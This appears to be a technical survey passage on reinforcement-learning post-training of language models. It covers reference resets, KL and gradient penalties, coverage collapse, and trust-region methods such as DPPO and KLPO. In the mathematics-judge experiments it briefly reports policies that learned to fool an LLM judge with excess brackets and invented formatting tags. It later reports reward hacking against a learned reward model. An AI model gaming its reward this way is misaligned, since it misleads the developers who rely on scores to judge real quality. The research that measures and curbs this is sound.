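A reference reset copies the current policy into the reference, which returns the measured divergence to zero. ProRL, a 2025 recipe, popularised resets. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL uses them because training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. ProRL also clears the optimiser's stored state at each reset.

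NVIDIA's researchers used the same technique in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight successive runs, usually resetting the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The first run ended with unstable training and falling scores. The second kept the same settings but started with a new reference and a cleared optimiser, and scores began to rise again. Because both changed at once, the run does not separate their effects. Later resets are harder still to interpret because the team often changed the data, the reward or the number of samples at the same time.

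It is surprising that a penalty with β = 0.0001 could dominate, since a divergence of 1,000 nats would add only 0.1 to the loss. Part of the explanation may be that the NVIDIA team used the k3 estimator, which contains the ratio π_ref/π and becomes enormous when the policy gives very low probability to text that is likely under the reference.

As noted earlier, k rounds with the same reward and coefficient β, each trained to its optimum, have the same result as one round with coefficient β/k. With π₀ as the original reference and πₖ as the policy after k rounds, the proof takes one line:

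πₖ ∝ πₖ₋₁·exp(r/β) ∝ πₖ₋₂·exp(2r/β) ∝ … ∝ π₀·exp(k·r/β)

If the coefficients differ between rounds, their reciprocals add up. The total divergence grows faster than the number of rounds. For normally distributed rewards, ten rounds produce 100 times the divergence of one.

Resetting the reference lets the policy keep improving under a penalty that is strong within each round, which is useful when a reliable check supplies the reward. If the reward comes from a learned model, each reset gives that model's errors more weight relative to the original policy.

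### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

The identity implies that resets should do no better than a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for training with and without resets. The table shows the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

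| Model | Supervised model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models substantially. With Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Lowering β to β/i in round i, while keeping the original reference, worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and β = 0.3 had a similar proxy reward to a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, roughly as the identity predicts, but a much higher gold reward. The two runs therefore scored well on the proxy in different ways.

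Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the optimum. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, if training continued well after the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, small random changes to the parameters reduced the reward less, so the policy was in a flatter region. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's current responses.

Their theory links flatness to accuracy by assuming that similar responses have similar true rewards. If the reward model gives two similar responses very different scores, at least part of the difference must be an error. A policy at a sharp peak of the proxy produces many such pairs, and a policy on a flat region produces few. Suppose the scores differ by more than K, while the true rewards differ by at most d < K. Each such pair then raises the reward model's expected Bradley–Terry loss above the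 best possible value by at least

2·(σ(K) − σ(d))²

With K = 2 and d = 0.5, this is about 0.13.

The proof also assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is a normal distribution over them, but text has no agreed measure of distance, and changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong. The theory also allows for a flat region where the proxy is wrong throughout. The experiments therefore provide more support for the account than the proof does.

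### Penalising the gradient instead of the divergence

If flat regions are what matters, a training program can look for them directly. Ackermann and colleagues propose maximising

J(θ) − γ·‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the squared norm exactly would require second derivatives. The program instead computes the gradient g, moves the parameters a small distance ε along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by ε, approximates the missing term. This raised the time for one policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in their mathematics runs, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The method needs no reference model.

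The table compares the methods on chat and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For chat, it gives win rates judged by a GPT-4.1 model. For GSM8K, it gives true accuracy after training on either a rule-based check or the score of a small language model judge.

| Regularisation | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Maths, check, 0.5B | Maths, judge, 0.5B | Maths, judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
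| None | 21.7% | 44.2% | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 27.1% | 49.2% | | | |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty in these two chat experiments, so their large advantage on summaries may not be general. The mathematics results support dropping the KL penalty only when the reward is reliable. The penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy when a program checked the answers. When a judge scored them instead, training the larger model without regularisation failed almost completely, even though the judge was given the correct answer. In the team's runs without regularisation, policies learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags.

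The gradient penalty also helped when a program checked the answers. On a harder set of mathematics problems, training without regularisation raised accuracy on the hardest fifth from 11.7% to 15.2%, but it then fell to 14.3% while accuracy on the easiest problems held steady. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose to 16.2%.

The comparison may understate what a KL penalty can do. In the mathematics experiments, the team used a β of 0.05 without tuning it. They also put the KL estimate in the loss, where even an accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient.

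### How the best responses can almost disappear

Huang and colleagues study a different problem with fixed references that can arise even when the reward is correct. They measure a policy's response coverage by the average number of samples needed to get one of the best responses. If the best response has probability 0.2, this number is 5. Training relies on sampling good responses, so it slows if the best ones become rare.

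Ordinary gradient ascent can lower the probability of the best response while raising the mean reward. Suppose a prompt has a best response worth 1, a good one worth 0.99, and 1,000 worthless ones. The initial policy gives the best response probability 0.2 and the good one 0.5, and divides the remaining 0.3 equally among the others. The mean reward is 0.695, so the top two responses have advantages of 0.305 and 0.295. But for a tabular softmax policy, REINFORCE multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, so a step of size 1 raises the logit of the best response by 0.06 and that of the good response by 0.15. The mean reward rises to 0.72, while the probability of the best response falls to 0.195.

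The good response continues to take probability from all the others. After 10,000 steps, the mean reward is about 0.99, but the best response's probability is roughly 0.01% and still falling. The best response's advantage is only 0.01, and the gradient multiplies this by the response's probability.

Huang and colleagues prove that this "coverage collapse" can be extreme. In their hard case, the initial policy gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6, so 13 samples would include it about 91% of the time. Yet the number of REINFORCE steps needed to reach and stay within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the slow convergence.

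The result holds for a KL penalty of any strength toward the initial policy. A strong penalty keeps the optimum too far from the maximum reward, while one weak enough to allow a nearly perfect policy does too little to restore the best response's probability once it has fallen. In the example above, β = 0.002 would let the optimum give the best response about 98% of the probability. But after that response's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.0001, the penalty adds only 0.002·log(2,000) ≈ 0.015 to its reward, and the gradient still multiplies the sum by 0.0001.

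The theorem shows that hard cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It covers only ε up to 1/64, with rewards of at most 1, so the reward at stake can be small, as it is in the example. The hard case also cannot be a single prompt with a reward of 0 or 1, because the mean reward would then equal the probability of a correct answer, and one could not rise while the other fell. Collapse on ordinary mathematics rewards would have to come from something else, such as sampling noise or interference between prompts.

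### How resets preserve coverage

With exact rounds, resets avoid the problem, because tilting never lowers the probability of the best response. In the example, one round with β = 1 raises it from 0.20 to 0.25. With β/t in place of β, the earlier bound for tilted policies shows that the mean reward after t rounds is at most

β·log(1/p)/t

below the maximum, where p is the initial probability of the best response. For p = 0.2 and β = 1, 161 rounds are enough to come within 0.01. Each round is a mirror descent step, and the penalty can remain strong because the policy only has to improve a little before the reference moves.

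Real training only approximates each round, and small errors could accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that training preserves coverage if every round ends close enough to its target. They also show that versions of PPO and GRPO with resets can get that close in a number of gradient steps that grows with 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. A strong penalty helps because it keeps the policy near both the reference and the round's target, where the gradient remains informative.

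With 100 rounds and an initial coverage of 5, the theorem requires each round to end within about 6 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its target. Training runs commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, usually with either no KL penalty or a fixed reference.

The guarantees for gradient steps also apply only to softmax linear policies, where a response's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights. The true reward must be a weighted sum of the same features. Training a language model also changes its features, so the theory explains why resets might help but does not show that they will.

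The theory predicts that resets help a policy maximise the proxy reward it trains on. It does not explain why the gold rewards differed in Ackermann and colleagues' comparison, where the proxy rewards were similar.

### Squared-loss training

A program can also stay near a recent policy without an explicit KL penalty. With the previous policy π_old as the reference, the earlier formula linking the reward to the optimal policy becomes

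β·log(π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)) = r(x,y) − b(x)

where b(x) = β·log Z(x). One can therefore treat training as a regression problem, and fit the log-ratio on the left to the shifted reward on the right by minimising

E[(β·log(π/π_old) − r + b)²], with y from π_old

The loss now increases when a probability moves far from its value under π_old, unless the reward justifies the change. After the update, the new policy becomes π_old. As Huang and colleagues explain, Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 use this kind of loss.

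The normaliser b(x) is hard to compute, so Kimi K2 replaces it with the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt. This changes the solution. The loss then equals the error in fitting the differences between rewards, plus

β²·KL(π_old‖π)²

The extra term pulls the policy towards π_old. In the toy example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, an exact round from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with β = 1 gives (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Minimising the loss with the mean reward gives about (0.23, 0.32, 0.45). Each round moves the policy less than an exact round would, but the next one starts from the improved policy, so the method can still approach the maximum reward. Huang and colleagues prove that the method preserves coverage for softmax linear policies, although their bound requires somewhat more steps than for PPO with resets.

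*REBEL* (2024) cancels b(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt, as DPO does. In its summarisation experiments, the reward also included a KL penalty toward the initial policy with a coefficient of 0.05, so those runs had both a moving and a fixed reference policy.

With the squared loss, where training ends also depends on which policy appears in the log-ratio. The related methods A\*-PO and SPO keep the initial policy there, and at the exact minimum they have the same solution as the ordinary penalised objective.

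### On-policy training without a penalty

A policy trained without the penalty can still stay close to where it began. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model under dozens of settings. The reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then measured how much each model had forgotten on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

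Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts this forgetting. Training large models repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so they used a small image classifier that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained in a quadratic fit.

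| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, from the original to the trained model | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |

Both divergences were measured on inputs from the new task, so computing them requires no data from the old tasks. The 0.96 figure applies only to the image classifier. In the language-model experiments, forward KL explained 71% of the variation, a lower figure that the team attributes partly to noisy estimates. The small gap between forward and reverse KL is weak evidence for preferring one direction.

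A further test supports the view that the final distribution matters more than the training algorithm. For the image task, the team could calculate which perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the original model in KL. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers worked much like GRPO, while a method that also learned from another model's wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit seems to come from learning on the policy's own samples.

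The theoretical explanation builds on the same fact as GDC's yes-or-no targets. The policy closest to the original that meets such a requirement keeps only the original's acceptable responses, in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues extend this result, proving that with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy to the original that is always correct.

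Their proof treats training as a series of exact projections. Ordinary gradient steps do not follow those projections, because they favour whichever correct answer is already more common, as in the earlier task of picking 1 or 2. On-policy training may therefore stay fairly close to the original model without finding the closest solution.

Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities. They did not study the largest models or training on samples from older policies, and they did not test whether adding a KL penalty would reduce forgetting further. InstructGPT's drops in score on public tests show that on-policy training can damage earlier abilities even with a KL penalty.

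## Trust regions around the sampling policy, 2025 to 2026

A method that drops the fixed reference still has to limit each update, because the policy is trained on responses that a slightly different policy generated. PPO's clipping limits the update by comparing the new policy with π_old, which it assumes generated the data. This assumption is often false in large training systems, so several teams instead compare the new policy with the sampling policy μ, using the probabilities that the system recorded as it generated each token.

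### Why the two policies differ

Part of the gap arises because responses come from an older version of the policy. If a program takes four gradient steps on each batch, the policy has changed three times before the last step. Asynchronous training, in which generation continues while the trainer updates the parameters, adds more delay. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes a response from the lag that builds up while the finished response waits for the trainer. In its experiments, accepting older responses slowed early training.

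Tool use makes the lag between the sampling policy and the policy being trained longer and harder to predict. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that episodes with tool use last minutes and end at unpredictable times, so workers keep generating with the last checkpoint they received. If a tool's response time varies, the lag has no fixed upper limit.

The sampling and training policies differ even with no lag. Most systems generate text with one piece of software, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the same parameters then give different probabilities because computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The effect is worst in mixture-of-experts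 models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks a layer selects, and every later layer then receives a different input.

Let p be a token's probability in the training software and q its probability in the generating software. Their ratio is

p/q = p + (1 − p)·e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two log-odds. Yu and colleagues found that the distribution of ε hardly depends on p. The ratio, however, depends on it strongly. A disagreement that doubles the odds gives a ratio of 1.99 for a token with p = 0.01 and 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99.

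Weighting each token's gradient by p/q corrects for the disagreement between p and q on average, but a few extreme ratios make the result very noisy. Developers therefore cap the ratio or discard tokens where it is extreme. They can also reduce the disagreement by using a more precise number format, or by recording the subnetworks chosen during generation and reusing them in training. Yu and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), which is tighter for high-probability tokens. On three mixture-of-experts models, this cap gave the highest average mathematics score of the corrections they compared.

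### An improvement bound for finite responses

TRPO's original guarantee becomes empty without discounting, and language-model training usually has none. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues derive a version for responses of at most T tokens:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′(π) − 2ξT(T−1)·D²

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the two next-token distributions at any point in any response. L′ is the gain that the surrogate objective predicts:

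L′(π) = E[r(x,y)·Σₜ (π(yₜ)/μ(yₜ) − 1)], with y from μ

The surrogate adds up the effects of changing one token at a time, so its error comes only from changes at one position combining with changes at a later one. A response of T tokens has T(T−1)/2 such pairs, each adding at most 4ξD² to the error, so the surrogate is exact for a single token.

Since L′ is at most 2ξTD, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if (T−1)·D is below 1, so longer responses require smaller updates. For a response of 1,000 tokens, no next-token distribution may move by more than about 0.001, and for 10,000 tokens the limit is 0.0001. Developers use thresholds of around 0.15, so the bound motivates their methods but does not guarantee that any particular update helps.

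Qi and colleagues also prove a bound whose penalty is 4ξ times the expected sum of the distances along a response. They consider it better suited to long responses because it grows with T instead of T². However, L′ is at most 2ξ times the same sum, so the right-hand side is never positive, and the bound can limit the harm from an update but cannot guarantee an improvement. *Stale but Stable* (2026), which uses the same bound to study asynchronous training, stresses that the penalty is summed over tokens, not averaged, so a long response accumulates more of it.

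Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashREINFORCE* that the text before each token still follows μ, so weighting that token by π/μ does not remove the error. For example, if an updated agent would begin by running a search but every recorded episode begins without one, reweighting the later tokens cannot show what the search would have returned.

### PPO's ratio as a one-sample estimate

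The total variation distance between two next-token distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. One can also write it as an average over tokens from μ:

TV(μ, π) = ½·E[|π(yₜ)/μ(yₜ) − 1|]

PPO's clipping acts when |π/μ − 1| exceeds a threshold such as 0.2. Qi and colleagues interpret this as a limit on total variation, which PPO estimates from one token. They show by example that this estimate is right on average but can be far off for an individual token.

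| Probability under μ | Probability under π | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Blocks a further increase |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows a further decrease |

The change in the second row moves 19 times as much probability as the change in the first, yet PPO blocks only the first. When the rare token is sampled, the estimated distance is half of |100 − 1|, or 49.5, although the true distance cannot exceed 1. Numerical differences between the two pieces of software make this worse because they affect the ratio most for unlikely tokens.

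Qi and colleagues tested whether this slows learning by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model without clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under μ. The reward rose substantially faster. In a larger model, the tokens that clipping blocked most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", which can affect the course of a solution.

### Masks based on divergence

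Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which removes a token from the gradient when the divergence between μ and π at that position exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the token's probability further from its value under μ. Like PPO, DPPO keeps updates that move the probability back toward that value.

Computing the full divergence would require storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. DPPO's binary approximation merges all tokens except the sampled one into a single category. Total variation then becomes |π(yₜ) − μ(yₜ)|, which needs only probabilities the program already has. With δ = 0.15, DPPO allows the probability of the rare token in the table to keep rising and stops that of the common token from falling further. With δ = 0.2, which the team used in most of its larger runs, it would still allow the common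 token's probability to fall slightly.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) adopts this rule and expresses it as PPO clipping with a range of 1 ± δ/μ. At δ = 0.15, a token with μ = 0.99 has a range of about 0.85 to 1.15, while the ratio of a token with μ = 0.0001 can rise to about 1,500.

Merging tokens can make the measured distance smaller than the true distance, but never larger. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.5 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the binary distance is zero and the true distance is 0.3. A more detailed version keeps the 20 most likely tokens separate and merges the rest. In one run, those 20 tokens accounted for at least 99.4% of the probability. The two versions performed about equally well in training.

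Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, also treat PPO's clipping as a one-sample estimate of total variation. They weight each sample's contribution by its probability under μ. For total variation, this gives half of |π − μ|, which leads to the same kind of limit as DPPO's. They got their best results by applying the weighting to a KL divergence, which raised average scores by 50% on mathematics and 14% on coding compared with the PPO-style estimate.

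### Training without a limit, or with the wrong anchor

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could solve at least some of the time. A model trained with a stable method should eventually solve all of them. Each batch held eight responses to each of 64 problems, and they took four gradient steps per batch.

Many programs recompute the probabilities of the sampled text with the training software before the first gradient step and use them in place of the recorded ones. The experiment compared the recorded and recomputed probabilities as anchors.

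| Limit on updates | Anchor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Collapse |
| None, with importance weights capped at 3 | | Earlier collapse |
| PPO-style clipping | Recomputed policy | Collapse |
| Divergence mask (DPPO) | Recomputed policy | Collapse |
| Divergence mask (DPPO) | Sampling policy μ | Stable, with nearly perfect reward |

If the anchor is recomputed, every ratio starts at 1 for each new batch, no matter how far the trained policy already is from μ. The limit therefore does not constrain that initial gap, which grew until training failed. Using the recorded probabilities also saves the extra pass, which the team estimates at about 25% of the training compute.

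Only a few updates seem to cause the collapse. In the unlimited method, the team blocked only those updates that lowered a token's probability in a poorly rewarded response after that probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to stabilise training. It was no longer enough when the team raised the threshold to 0.8 or measured the fall from the recomputed policy.

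In larger tests with 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, DPPO trained more steadily and improved faster than the ratio-based alternatives. On one mixture-of-experts model, it did so even without replaying the subnetwork choices, while the alternatives did replay them. These runs capped importance weights at 5 by default, although a cap of 3 had been harmful in the smaller test.

Other results suggest that Qi and colleagues go too far in calling a trust region essential and a recomputed anchor detrimental. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy without a trust region dropped in three of six settings but was already strong in some of the others. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that an AI agent reproduced a result by Hou and colleagues on training with old responses. At two model sizes, training collapsed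 once the responses were too old, but a "decoupled" importance-sampling correction kept it stable. "Decoupled" usually refers to methods that clip around one policy and correct for having sampled from another, which is the design that failed for Qi and colleagues.

*MintAct* (2026), a recipe for agents that operate computers, also handles old checkpoints and software differences separately and clips around an intermediate policy. Whether clipping around such a policy works may depend on the size of the software mismatch and how the program corrects for it. Qi and colleagues deliberately used a low-precision number format that exposes this mismatch.

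### Smooth penalties

A mask switches a gradient off at the boundary but does not pull the policy back once it has crossed. Yao and colleagues replace the mask with a quadratic penalty. For each token with ratio ρ = π/μ and advantage A, their method, DRPO, maximises

ρ·A − (|A|/(2δ))·μ·(ρ − 1)²

When an update moves a probability away from μ, the penalty multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by 1 − |π − μ|/δ. Suppose μ = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and the advantage is positive. The multiplier is 0.5 when π reaches 0.6, zero at 0.7, and −0.5 at 0.8, where the gradient lowers the probability. The boundary is the same for every advantage because |A| scales both the gain and the penalty. Removing |A| from the penalty made training less stable.

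DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six settings. The explanation is harder to check, because the paper reports using a threshold of 12.5 in its experiments. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so with δ = 12.5 in the formula above, the multiplier would stay between 0.92 and 1.08 and never change sign. The reported threshold may be on a different scale.

### Predicting the effect of an update

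DPPO measures the size of the divergence from many tokens, but like PPO it judges the direction of an update from the sampled token alone. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, instead calculate whether the next step would raise KL(μ‖π). For a step that makes the sampled token k more likely, the rate of change is

(π_k − μ_k) − Σᵢ πᵢ(πᵢ − μᵢ)

The first term has the same sign as PPO's test. The second accounts for the other tokens, whose probabilities must also change. Suppose the sampling policy μ is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the current policy is (0.7, 0.09, 0.21). The third token is slightly more likely than it was under μ, so with a positive advantage and a threshold of 0.15 nats, DPPO would block a further increase. But the rate of change is 0.01 − 0.12 = −0.11, so the increase would bring the distribution closer to μ, because it takes probability from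 the first token, which is too likely relative to μ.

The two tests rarely disagree. In 61 trial batches, an average of 1,435 tokens per batch lay outside the trust region, and the tests differed on about 82 of them. Divergence then rose after 34.2% of the updates that only the predictive test allowed and 36.9% of those that only the older test allowed. The predictive test had the lower rate in 38 of the 61 batches, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Training with the predictive test gave higher accuracy than DPPO in all four settings, but the token-level evidence for the mechanism is weak.

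### Rejecting whole episodes

Removing one token from the gradient does not change the context of the remaining tokens. Hu and colleagues therefore discard an entire episode if its binary KL divergence, averaged over tokens, exceeds a threshold. Their method uses no reference model and only one response per prompt.

With the filter, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improved its average AIME accuracy from 21.7% to 33.7% over 6,000 updates, training on responses about four updates old. Without it, accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 updates. In another comparison, filtering single tokens led to collapse near update 1,200. The filter mattered less in a 30-billion-parameter model trained on responses about eight updates old. After 1,000 updates, runs with and without it all scored between 64.0% and 66.5% on a set of mathematics tests.

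The filter averages divergence over tokens, whereas the error bound depends on the total. An episode of 10,000 tokens can therefore pass with ten times the total divergence of an episode of 1,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues chose the average so that one threshold would work at every length, since a sum or maximum tends to grow with episode length. In their earlier runs, a filter that required the geometric mean of an episode's ratios to stay between 0.999 and 1.001 rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

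### KLPO and the sampling policy as reference

Zhang's method, KL-regularized policy optimization (KLPO), uses the sampling policy as the reference in a KL penalty. It maximises E[f] − β·KL(π‖μ), where f is a reward or an advantage. Like the squared-loss methods described earlier, it uses least squares on data from μ to fit the equation for the optimum π*:

β·log(π*/μ) = f − c

where c is the normalising constant.

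The regression needs no importance weights because the equation holds for each response separately. Ordinary policy-gradient methods estimate an average over π, so they must reweight samples from μ. The regression's exact solution is the same whichever policy supplies the samples, provided that the samples cover every response and the network can represent the optimum. A ratio of 100 enters the regression as log 100 ≈ 4.6 instead of multiplying the gradient by 100.

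Kimi K2's squared loss has the same form, but it uses the mean reward for c, which adds an extra pull toward the old policy. Zhang shows that the best c for the current policy is the mean of f under μ plus β·KL(μ‖π), which removes this pull. In the toy example with β = 1 and μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the mean reward of 0.70 and the divergence of 0.33 from μ to the optimum add up to the exact constant, log Z = 1.03.

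One response per prompt is not enough to estimate these quantities for whole responses. The main version of KLPO therefore works token by token, with f as the token's advantage under μ. Advantages average to zero, so c is β times the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Zhang proves that the final reward can replace the unknown advantage without biasing the gradient, as long as the program subtracts from each token's gradient its average under μ. The proof allows for unpredictable tool results, and the method needs neither a value network nor a group of responses.

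The exact version requires the sampling policy's full next-token distributions. Drawing a few extra tokens at each position gives the right gradient on average. Storing only the sampled token's probability uses the fewest resources, but the resulting approximation is biased. Each checkpoint that supplied data has its own optimum, so training on a mixture produces a compromise between them. The token-level optimum also generally differs from the tilted optimum over whole responses. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work, so there is not yet evidence that KLPO trains better models than masks or smooth penalties.

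### Total drift and errors in the reward

A limit around μ applies only until the system starts generating with a newer checkpoint. With δ = 0.15, a token's probability can rise from 0.05 to 0.95 in six rounds without exceeding the limit in any round. The limit makes each update more reliable, but it does not bound the policy's total distance from where training began. It also does not correct the reward, which every method in this section takes as given.

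In one DPPO experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. After 150 steps, its length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59.4% to 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. Between steps 150 and 450, the learned reward rose from 51.3 to 70.3, but later checkpoints did worse on the benchmark, which the team attributes to reward hacking. The team used the benchmark scores to choose which checkpoint to report.
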